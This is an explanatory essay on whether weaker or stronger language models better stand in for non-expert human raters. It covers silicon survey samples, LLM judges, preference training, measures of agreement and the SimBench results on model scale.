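# Whether Weaker Models Are Better Proxies for Non-Expert Human Judgment

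## Using language models in place of human raters

Researchers and companies now ask language models, which are computer programs that produce text, questions they would once have asked people. A pollster might ask a model how voters feel about immigration, and a chatbot developer might ask one model which of two replies from another is better. A model used this way is a proxy for a defined group of people, because its answers replace theirs. Often that group is the general public or other people with no special training in the subject, and their judgment is called lay, or non-expert, judgment. A doctor who rates medical advice provides expert judgment.

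The strongest models now outperform most people at many tasks that have right answers. Ordinary people often make mistakes, so a weaker model, meaning one that does worse at these tasks, might represent them better than a stronger one. Some researchers find this almost obvious, while others think stronger models represent people better.

### Base models, post-trained models and personas

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text, picks one, appends it and repeats. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) compares this to a search engine's autocomplete, on a far greater scale. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American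 Association for Public Opinion Research, loosely likens parameters to the coefficients of a regression. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had about 175 billion of them. Because a model usually picks tokens partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question.

A base model has learned only to continue text, by training on a huge collection of web pages and other writing. Given the line "Is it safe to take melatonin every night?", it may continue with a sensible reply, a bad reply like those people post on forums, or three more questions about sleep, because all of these follow similar lines somewhere in its training text. Developers then adapt the base model to make it useful, a stage called post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, include in this stage instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do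 what users ask, and reasoning training, which teaches it to reach correct answers through written-out steps. A post-trained model answers the melatonin question, usually much as a careful reference work would. The chatbots that the public uses are post-trained models.

A researcher can use a persona prompt to instruct a model to answer as a particular person. The description can be as short as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", as in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026). Binz and colleagues instead put a mock interview before the task, in which the interviewee answers questions about age, nationality and education. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) sorts the prompts in earlier studies by the format that introduces the role and by the words that signal the person's demographics. A persona prompt changes the text that the model continues but not the model's parameters,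 so it can only elicit what the model learned in training.

### Silicon samples, LLM judges and synthetic feedback

A silicon sample is a set of model answers that a researcher treats as answers from survey respondents. Lam and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues and describe the usual procedure. The researcher writes a respondent's demographic details into a persona prompt, asks a survey question, records the answer and resets the model before the next question, repeating this until every persona has a full questionnaire. A faster version asks for all the answers in one long prompt. The uses differ in how much depends on the model's answers. Rothschild and colleagues start with pretesting, where researchers use model answers to find confusing questions before any person sees them. More depends on the answers when they fill in for missing respondents, and most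 when they replace respondents entirely, as some vendors now offer. The task force prefers the term "synthetic responses" because the method is not a sampling design. Some pollsters refuse to use it. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Pew's methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, says that the organisation interviews only real people.

A large language model (LLM) judge scores or compares outputs in place of a human rater. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of the work such judges take over. In one, non-experts rate from 1 to 5 how plausibly a remark belongs to a telephone conversation; in the other, an expert scores a German translation of a product review from 0 to 100. An LLM judge may score a single answer, choose between two, or compare an answer with a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's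 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints sample prompts for the first two formats, and both open with "You are an expert evaluator," which asks the model for an expert's judgment rather than a prediction of what the public would think.

Synthetic feedback consists of preference labels, scores or simulated user reactions that one model produces and developers use to train another. It has spread largely because it costs less than human feedback. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a single human preference label in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a model's label costs under a cent. User simulators play the human side of a conversation, and *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) suggests that a more human-like simulator could supply the reward for training assistants that work better with people.

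### How preference labels train a model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In plain steps it runs as follows.

1. Developers train a base model further on examples of good answers to instructions.
2. The resulting model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people compare the answers and mark the ones they prefer.
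3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number.
4. Developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

In practice they go round this loop many times, with fresh comparisons and new reward models.

The reward model usually uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). If 70 raters in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting gap in rewards is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 95 in 100 prefer A, the gap is about 2.9. More disagreement among raters therefore produces a smaller gap. If a labeller always picks A, the best-fitting gap grows without limit unless developers constrain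 it by other means.

A model can replace people in writing the example answers in step 1 and in making the comparisons in step 2. The best-known early case of a model making the comparisons is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. As Lambert describes it, a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers labelled (A) and (B), and principles from a written list, such as whether an answer is truthful. It selects the answer that is of higher quality and fits the principle better, without being asked which answer most people would choose. Training then proceeds as before. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while model labels are low in noise and high in bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias they all share.

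### The argument for weaker models

The case for preferring a weaker model as a lay proxy has four premises.

1. Lay raters make characteristic errors, and they disagree with one another.
2. Weaker models also make more errors than stronger ones, and their answers vary more.
3. The errors of weaker models are the same errors that lay raters make.
4. Stronger models lose these errors and cannot restore them on request.

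Lay raters make mistakes and disagree with one another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that human evaluators often give inconsistent assessments, especially on subjective tasks, and may struggle to assess long or complex outputs. Bavaresco and colleagues conjecture that non-experts may judge a text by its surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field.

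Weaker models make more errors by definition, but their answers do not necessarily vary more, since a model can make the same error every time. Variation in a model's answers is also different from disagreement among people. Two neighbours who disagree about melatonin will usually still disagree next week, each for their own reasons, whereas a model that gives different answers to the same question may only be picking at random.

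The case for using a weaker model as a proxy depends mostly on the claim that it makes the same errors as laypeople. Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no questions, the typical layperson and a weak model are each wrong 30% of the time, and a strong model is wrong 5% of the time. If the weak model errs on exactly the same questions as the layperson, the two always agree, while the strong model agrees with the layperson on at most 75% of the questions. But if each model's errors are independent of the layperson's, the weak model agrees with the layperson on 58% of the questions and the strong model on 68%. The strong model is then the closer match, despite its much lower error rate, because the layperson is usually right. With these error rates, the weak model would have to share nearly half of the layperson's mistakes to match the strong model's 68%.

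Weaker models may make some of the same mistakes as non-experts. Models learn from what people write, including misconceptions, and a model that knows little about a subject may well repeat popular misconceptions about it. But small models also make mistakes that few adults do, such as losing track of a "not" in a long sentence.

Binz and colleagues propose a mechanism for the loss of human errors in stronger models. Heuristics and biases shape human decisions, and base models may learn them from text, but reasoning training may then overwrite them because it optimises for correct responses. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) uses the term "hyper-accuracy distortion" for a related worry, that greater capability may make models worse at simulating people who decide by rule of thumb and often decide badly. The two accounts imply different choices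 of model. If post-training removes the errors, a researcher could use a base model, possibly a very large one. A weak model is necessary only if capability itself removes them. Neither substitute would be needed if a persona prompt could bring the errors back, because the researcher could then use the strong model and ask for them.

Even with all four premises granted, "weaker" needs a lower limit. A model that cannot follow the question represents nobody.

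### The argument for stronger models

According to the rival argument, a proxy's job is to predict people's judgments, which it can do without sharing their beliefs. A good pharmacist does not believe that antibiotics cure colds, but can estimate fairly well how many customers do, thanks to long experience with them. Such predictions require knowledge of who holds which beliefs, what persuades them, and which questions they misread. Text contains a lot of this knowledge, and a model that learns to continue a forum thread has to learn what sort of person posts there and what that person is likely to say next. Better models continue text better, so they should also have learned more about people, including the mistakes people make.

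Whether this knowledge grows with general ability is an open question in principle. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) suggest that building larger models in the current way may also improve the simulation of people, or that simulation may be independent of general capability and need separate work. One reason they give for doubt is that developers train models for tasks with clear right answers, while simulating a population means matching a distribution of opinions. Rothschild and colleagues also point out that training text need not be representative, and a model can hardly know much about people who rarely appear in it.

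The pharmacist comparison also assumes that the expert's knowledge will show in the answer. But a pharmacist asked to guess what customers think will not report the pharmacology by mistake. Both arguments depend on whether a strong model can separate what it knows from what lay people think as reliably as the pharmacist does, which is the same issue as whether it can reproduce lay errors on request.

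### Two answers about melatonin

Suppose a developer is comparing two answers to a woman who asks whether she can take melatonin every night. Answer A is long, warm and confident, and says that nobody can take too much melatonin because it is a natural hormone. Answer B is shorter and hedged. It says that short-term use looks safe for most adults, that evidence on long-term use is limited, and that she should talk to a doctor if she takes other medicines. Suppose doctors choose B, but 65 of 100 adults without medical training choose A.

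A weak model asked for its own verdict on which answer is better may choose A about two times in three, because it lacks the pharmacology knowledge and favors confident, friendly text. It would then be a fair proxy for non-experts because its choices resemble theirs, while a strong model that chose B every time would be a poor one. The strong model may be the better proxy if both are instead asked to estimate other people's verdicts, such as how many of 100 adults without medical training would choose A. It may come close to 65, having learned how much people trust the word "natural", while the weak model may have no idea and answer 50 or 90.

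Either success might not carry over to other cases. The strong model's estimate might be 20 if it gives the falsehood in A as much weight when predicting other people's choices as when making its own. The weak model might have chosen A mainly because A came first. If so, it would switch to B when the order was reversed, while most of the 65 people would still choose A.

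## What "weaker", "non-expert" and "good proxy" mean

Whether weaker models are better proxies for non-expert judgment depends on which models count as weak, which people count as non-experts, and what a proxy has to get right. Each of these can be defined in several ways, and a finding that holds under one definition can fail under another.

### Six ways to be weaker

A "weaker" model may have fewer parameters than another, or have been trained with less computation. It may score lower on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, reason less before it answers, or have gone through less post-training. Or it may be worse at the particular task a researcher gives it. Scale refers to parameters and training computation, and capability refers to how well a model does on tasks with right answers.

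Models can rank differently even by parameter count and by training computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, by the usual rule of thumb. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes more computation to train than one with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. Reasoning and post-training can also vary without changing the number of parameters. A base model and its post-trained version are the same size, and a researcher can ask the same assistant to answer immediately or to write out its reasoning first.

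A researcher who picks "the weaker model" by price or benchmark score may end up with the better rater, because skill at a particular task can differ from general capability. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compared human annotators, the people who label or rate the items in a dataset, with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller, cheaper and generally less capable GPT-4o-mini. In one task, crowd workers sorted pairs of words such as "shark" and "sharp" into 16 kinds of relation. GPT-4o gave the majority's answer on 38% of the items and GPT-4o-mini on 24%. GPT-4o-mini did better on two other tasks. When annotators rated the quality of prompts from 1 to 5, 80% of the time its ratings were at least as close to the other annotators' as a randomly chosen annotator's were, compared with 76% for GPT-4o. For features of skin lesions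 in photographs, the figures were 73% and 62%.

The same pattern holds for newer models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical test to assess whether 18 models could replace human raters. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a far more capable OpenAI model, each passed on 8 of 17 datasets, although the researchers tried one more way of prompting Gemma. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 41% of datasets when it answered directly and 29% when it reasoned step by step.

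### Why lay and expert judgments differ

In the melatonin example, 65 of 100 adults without medical training chose Answer A, the confident one with the false claim. Different causes could produce the same result. Some of these adults may not know that a natural hormone can do harm in large amounts. Others may know it but value a warm, clear reply more than a complete one. Some may have judged by surface features such as length and tone. A few may have no real preference and would choose B if asked again tomorrow, so their choices are noise.

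A researcher can tell these causes apart by changing what the raters see and by repeating the question. If people switch to B after reading a short note about doses, they lacked knowledge. If they read and believe the note but still prefer A, they probably value something the doctors do not. Rewriting both answers to the same length and tone shows how much length and tone affected the choice, and asking the same people again a week later measures the noise in their judgments.

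A proxy can match one of these causes and miss the others. A small model may resemble the public in lacking information about doses and favoring long answers, but differ in giving no weight to warmth. A model that picks at random reproduces only the noise. The mismatch shows up when circumstances change. If a news story teaches the public about melatonin doses, the people who lacked that knowledge will change their minds, while the small model will keep choosing A.

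Expertise also comes in degrees. Calderon and colleagues propose giving an experienced dermatologist's labels more weight than an intern's, but even the intern knows far more about skin than most people. Studies that compare a model with "non-experts" may have recruited interns, crowd workers or a sample of the public, so their results may differ.

### Resemblance and prediction

A proxy resembles laypeople if it answers as they would because it shares their limits and errors. It predicts their answers if it estimates what they would say, regardless of its own answer. The pharmacist predicts how customers would answer without resembling them. A ten-year-old who thinks antibiotics cure colds resembles those customers, but probably could not estimate how many people agree.

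The answers alone do not always show which of the two a model is doing. If a model picks Answer A 65 times in 100, it may have a poor grasp of pharmacology, or it may have learned how the public talks about melatonin. The wording of the question is a better guide, since a researcher can ask for the model's own verdict or for an estimate of other people's. Persona prompts are harder to classify, because a model answering as a 40-year-old bus driver has to predict the driver's view but states it as a verdict.

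A model doesn't resemble people where its limits differ from theirs, and it predicts them poorly where it has a false picture of them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of research that simulates human subjects, describes a case of the second problem, in which models that answered as members of a demographic group came closer to what outsiders say about the group than to what its members say about themselves.

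### Measures of closeness

Agreement with the majority is the share of items on which the model gives the most common human answer. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret. Individual people also depart from the majority, so, as Omar and colleagues point out, even a human would not score perfectly, and a score of 0.6 may be good or poor. Some researchers therefore compare the model with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used long interviews to simulate about 1,000 people. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

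Total variation distance compares whole splits of opinion. If pᵢ is the share of people who choose answer i and qᵢ is the model's share, the distance is

½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0 for identical splits to 1 for splits that do not overlap. It also equals the smallest share of people who would have to change their answers for the splits to match. Small samples inflate it. For example, two groups of 50 people drawn from a public that divides 60/30/10 over three answers would typically be about 0.10 apart by chance.

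A researcher can also vary a case and check whether the share choosing A shifts in the same direction in the model as among people. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people, which a researcher would have missed by checking only the effects that were. Models also tended to exaggerate the size of real effects.

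When questions have right answers, we can compare two raters' mistakes. If the raters have error rates e₁ and e₂ and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share c = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂ of the items. If the observed share is o, their overlap beyond chance is (o − c) / (1 − c), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors on exactly the same items. The layperson and the weak model in the earlier example are each wrong 30% of the time, so c is 0.58. If they are both wrong on the same 20% of items, o is 0.80 and the overlap is 0.52. Raw agreement is a poor substitute because two accurate raters often agree just by being right.

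A stricter measure is how often both choose the same wrong answer on the items they both get wrong. On yes-or-no questions this is always 100%. With four options, two raters who pick among the three wrong ones at random will match a third of the time, so only a higher figure suggests a shared misconception. Researchers who simulate students use this measure because a teacher needs to know which mistake a student will make.

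A proxy can do well on all of these and still mislead. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression that used them was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the errors correlate with a variable the researcher is studying. For example, a proxy that slightly overstates how much older people like a product and slightly understates how much younger people like it can get the average right but the age gap badly wrong.

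A model may also have memorised the published results it seems to predict. Hullman and colleagues advise researchers who substitute model answers for human ones to use models with documented training data, or to study only material from after a model's training cut-off. The largest commercial models, which several studies have found to mimic people best, seldom come with such documentation.

### Three answers and a 60/30/10 split

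Suppose 60% of lay raters choose answer A, 30% choose B and 10% choose C. A strong model always answers A. A weak model answers A 35% of the time, B 40% and C 25%. The table compares both models with an even split across the three answers and with a noisy version of the strong model, which answers A 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random.

| | A / B / C (%) | Majority answer correct? | Distance from lay split | Chance of matching a random lay rater |
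| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lay raters | 60 / 30 / 10 | | 0 | 0.46 |
| Strong model | 100 / 0 / 0 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weak model | 35 / 40 / 25 | No | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Even split | 33 / 33 / 33 | No | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Strong model with noise | 60 / 20 / 20 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The strong model's distance is half of 40 + 30 + 10 percentage points, or 0.40. The weak model's is half of 25 + 10 + 15, or 0.25. The weak model has the smaller distance even though only the strong model gets the majority right. The smaller distance alone does not show that the weak model captures the variety of lay opinion.

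That would be a mistake, because the even split requires no knowledge of people and its distance of 0.27 is still almost as good as the weak model's. (SimBench, a benchmark for simulated survey answers, scores models against an even split.) The noisy strong model does better still. Its distance of 0.10 is about what a second group of 50 real people would achieve, although the noise carries no information about anyone. On another question, where the public splits 10/30/60 and the strong model still favours A, the same method would give a distance of 0.50.

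Differences between people's judgments are stable, and they also have a structure that random choices lack. People who share one opinion tend to share others, and the proportion of people on each side changes from case to case. To test whether a model has captured any of this, a researcher needs many questions and, ideally, several answers from each person.

Agreement misleads in the other direction, because a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with people more often than they agree with each other. The strong model matches a random lay rater 60% of the time, while two lay raters give the same answer only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Yet the model's answers never reflect the 40% of raters who chose something else.

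### How many human ratings a proxy saves

Another way to value a proxy is to count the human ratings it makes unnecessary. Suppose a developer wants to know the average lay rating of a chatbot's replies. Lay people rate a random sample of n replies, and a model rates the same n replies and an unlimited number of others. The developer can then combine the two sets of ratings with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

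Let Y be the average human rating of the n replies, F the model's average rating of the same replies, and M the model's average over all replies. If F is higher than M, the sample happens to contain replies that the model rates highly. If the model's ratings tend to rise and fall with people's, the human average is then probably a little too high as well. The developer therefore corrects it:

estimate = Y − λ(F − M)

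The correction averages out to zero for any fixed λ, so the estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased. Let σ² be the variance of individual human ratings, τ² the variance of the model's ratings, and C the covariance between them. The variance of the estimate is then

(σ² − 2λC + λ²τ²) / n

This is smallest when λ = C/τ², where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, with ρ = C/(στ) the correlation between proxy and human ratings. Human ratings alone would give σ²/n. With the proxy's help, n human ratings are therefore worth n/(1 − ρ²), a gain by a factor of

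1 / (1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.33, for 0.7 it is 1.96, and for 0.9 it is 5.26. So a proxy has to be very good before it saves most of the human work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the equivalent rule for planning a study. Predictions that explain half of the variation in people's answers roughly halve the number of people needed, though the rule becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 human ratings.

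Gains in practice have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35. In two large social surveys, with 100 human responses each as ground truth, the gain was at most 14%.

Better models may not raise this factor much, because people are inconsistent. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at r, even a perfect prediction of each person's stable view correlates with a single answer at only √r, so the factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the best possible proxy doubles the effective size of the human sample.

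By this measure, a proxy's average bias doesn't matter, because the human sample corrects it, but noise makes the proxy less useful. Suppose a model has a correlation of 0.7 with people on a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common. Replacing half of its verdicts with coin flips lowers the correlation to 0.35 and the factor from 1.96 to 1.14. In the 60/30/10 example, neither model would reduce the number of human ratings needed on that question, even though the weak model has the smaller distance, because the strong model's answer never varies and the weak model's variation is unrelated to which person is answering.

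### The limit on judges that are worse than the model they judge

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) studied how far an LLM judge can reduce the number of true scores needed to evaluate a new model that may be better than the judge. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, each of the new model's answers has a true score, which is expensive to obtain, and a cheap score from the judge, both either 1 or 0. They proved that an unbiased method that uses only these scores, and not the content of the questions, can reduce the number of true scores needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores.

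Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when a judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's answers are good. Such a judge can at best double the value of the human sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are good and the judge scores 900 of the 1,000 correctly. At best, it rejects all 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the judge multiplies the value of the human sample by 1.8. The limit is higher for better judges, and one that makes half as many errors as the new model could in principle reach a factor of four.

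Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B on MMLU. High agreement did not guarantee savings. In the example above, a judge that approves every answer agrees with the true scores 90% of the time but saves nothing.

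The theorem also holds when the target is lay opinion, because the proof uses only how often the two scores agree. Dorner and colleagues include contests in which the score records whether a rater preferred the model's answer to a rival's. But a judge is then "worse than the model it evaluates" if it matches lay verdicts less often than that model wins them. A judge that knows pharmacology very well can be worse in this sense than one that knows little, if the public keeps choosing Answer A.

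The condition will also hold less often. Leading models answer 80% or 90% of the questions on many tests correctly, but a model competing against equals wins only about half its contests. The limit then doesn't apply to any proxy that matches lay verdicts more than half the time, though this alone doesn't bring large savings. With a win rate of one half and errors that fall evenly on both sides, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Agreement of 70% gives a savings factor of 1.19, and a factor of two requires about 85% agreement.

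People may disagree too much for any proxy to reach that level. In the MT-Bench data that Calderon and colleagues used, pairs of expert annotators gave the same verdict 66% of the time, with ties as a third option. For the melatonin answers, no proxy can match more than 65% of individual verdicts unless it knows something about the person choosing. When the target is lay opinion, disagreement among people is likely to limit savings more than the theorem does.

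### The alternative annotator test

Developers who keep some human raters care about savings, while others want to know whether a model can replace human raters entirely. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes-or-no answer to that second question by leaving out one person at a time.

1. At least three people and the model label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
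2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Maria. For each item, the researcher finds the share of the remaining people whose label matches the model's and the share whose label matches Maria's. For numerical ratings, closeness takes the place of matching.
3. The model wins the item if it matches the others at least as well as Maria does. Maria wins it if she matches them at least as well as the model does. A tie counts as a win for both.
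4. The researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from Maria's win rate, because the model is cheaper. A t-test then checks whether the model's win rate is significantly above what remains. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts the results for the number of tests.
6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

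Suppose Maria and Tom label an item A, Li labels it B, and the model labels it A. If we set Li aside, the model matches both Maria and Tom while Li matches neither, so the model wins. If we set Maria aside, she and the model each match Tom but not Li, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test with six models on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some form of prompting on every dataset except MT-Bench. They also proved that, for labels, the ideal judge under this test always gives the majority vote. This standard suits tasks that need a single label per item, but it is poor for representing a divided public.

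In the 60/30/10 example, with a large panel and many questions, the strong model matches the other panel members at least as well as a random member does every time. The random member does at least as well as the strong model 60% of the time, so the strong model passes. The weak model does at least as well as the random member 54% of the time, and the member does at least as well as the weak model 82% of the time, so the weak model fails even with the most generous allowance. Total variation distance ranked the weak model above the strong one.

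In a variant for a single expert, the researcher checks whether the model's labels or a non-expert's are closer to the expert's. This can show that a model is a good substitute for expert judgment. To tell whether a model judges more like laypeople than like experts, a researcher needs both groups to rate the same items.

Omar and colleagues, who include all three designers of the original test, adapted it for data in which different people label different items. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. They measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model passes if the evidence shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. If human agreement is 0.4, disagreement is 0.6, so agreement must fall by less than 0.06. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71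 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. In 49 of those 71, adding the model raised agreement above the human level.

Higher agreement helps a researcher who wants one reliable label but harms one who wants the public's range of views. For the second purpose, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a model if it makes the panel noticeably more consistent than people are. They also suggest testing separately within demographic groups. In their simulations with two groups of raters, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed the standard test when the larger group dominated the panel.

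A model that answers at random can pass this test too, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In simulations, such a model began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fall below that threshold, so a pass on such data is weak evidence that a model judges as people do.

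## Survey answers and model scale

Opinion surveys offer the largest body of evidence on how well models stand in for the public, because thousands of people have already answered the same questions. Most of these questions have no right answer, so a strong model's extra knowledge gives it no obvious reason to disagree with ordinary people. If more capable models match the public less well, the cause must be something other than their extra knowledge.

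### The first silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2022) gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories modelled on respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) quotes one of the results that made the method popular. The simulated voters chose Mitt Romney in the 2012 presidential election with an average probability of 39.1%, and the real ones with 40.4%. These are group averages, and *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu et al., 2026) points out that the early studies compared whole distributions without checking whether the model had the right answer for any particular person.

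In 2024 Bisbee and colleagues built a similar sample with ChatGPT and got far less encouraging results. Every synthetic average fell within one standard deviation of the ANES average, but that is a loose standard. If people's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points, a synthetic average can be off by 20 points and still meet it. The synthetic answers were also much too alike. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), Bisbee and colleagues also found that the sign of an effect flipped in roughly a third of cases. A researcher might conclude, for example, that older people feel warmer towards some group when they feel cooler.

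ChatGPT was more capable than GPT-3, but it was also post-trained, while GPT-3 was a base model, and the researchers in the two studies measured different things. Any of these differences could explain ChatGPT's worse results. Separating these explanations requires models that differ only in size or only in post-training.

### How SimBench scores a model

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and choices between gambles. It tests 45 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each test case gives the model a multiple-choice question and a description of a group, such as US workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the model has to predict the share of the group that chose each option. There are 7,167 cases about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower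 groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

The score starts from total variation distance. If D is the distance between the model's split and the human one, and D₀ is the average distance between an even split and the human answers in the same dataset, then

S = 100 × (1 − D/D₀)

A perfect match scores 100, a model that does only as well as an even split scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. For the question on which lay raters divided 60/30/10, D₀ is 0.27 if it is set from that question alone. The weak model that answered 35/40/25 then scores 6, and the strong model that always answered A scores −50. If the strong model were instead asked what share of people would choose each answer and said 70/20/10, it would score about 62.

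Results therefore depend heavily on how a model is asked, and Hu and colleagues used two methods. They asked post-trained models to state percentages, which is prediction. For base models, they read off the probability of each answer letter as the next token, which is closer to answering as a member of the group. When they used this second method on post-trained models, scores dropped for every model they tried, often to far below zero. A chatbot with a high SimBench score can estimate how the public divides, but a thousand answers sampled from it might not divide the same way.

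### Larger models scored higher

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, so its estimates were still closer to an even split than to the human answers. Most models scored below 20. The table gives the scores for two families of open-weight models that come in several sizes.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 base | Qwen2.5 post-trained | Llama 3.1 base | Llama 3.1 post-trained |
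| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 | | |
| 7 or 8 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.1 | −0.2 |
| 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 | | |
| 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 | | |
| 70 or 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| 405 billion | | | | 28.4 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in model size adds roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of the same size requires adding more parameters than the last. Ten models scored below zero, and none had more than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues therefore warn against using small models for simulation.

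Larger models did not always score higher. The Llama base model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 70 billion, and Google's post-trained Gemma 3 gained nothing between 12 billion and 27 billion. The smaller model also did better in a pair of Llama models that other researchers had trained further on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments. The 8-billion-parameter version, Minitaur, scored 14.5, and the 70-billion-parameter version, Centaur, scored 8.5. Each beat the base model it came from. Training on human choices can evidently improve scores more than a ninefold increase in size does, at least among base models, whose scores vary little with size anyway.

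Scores also rose with general capability. Across eight models, the SimBench score had a correlation of 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, but only 0.48 with results on competition mathematics. With so few models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.69 to 0.99 for MMLU-Pro and from slightly negative to nearly 0.9 for mathematics. The link with broad knowledge looks real, but the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

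Longer reasoning did not consistently improve scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason before answering, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned more. Telling two other models to think step by step changed their scores by −1.4 and +0.3. Hu and colleagues suspect that written-out reasoning makes a model treat people as more deliberate than they are. That explanation would fit the worry about "hyper-accuracy", but losses of about a point are weak evidence for it.

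### Consensus and divided questions

Post-training raised scores on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were most divided. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly. The gain was up to 40 points where people mostly agreed, shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8.

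Many questions of lay judgment are near or past that point. A 60/30/10 split has a normalised entropy of 0.82, and the 65/35 split over the melatonin answers has a normalised entropy of 0.93.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by what each stage of training penalises. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, so the model learns to spread its probability widely. Preference training rewards a model for finding one answer that raters like and penalises it little for ignoring the others. They estimate that instruction tuning adds about 6.5 points directly, probably because the model follows the task better, and takes away 1.7 by narrowing its answers.

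Some of the base models' advantage on divided questions may come from the scoring. Because D₀ is an average over a whole dataset, a program that always gave an even split would score above zero where people are divided and below zero where they agree. A base model that was merely unsure would also score well on the divided questions.

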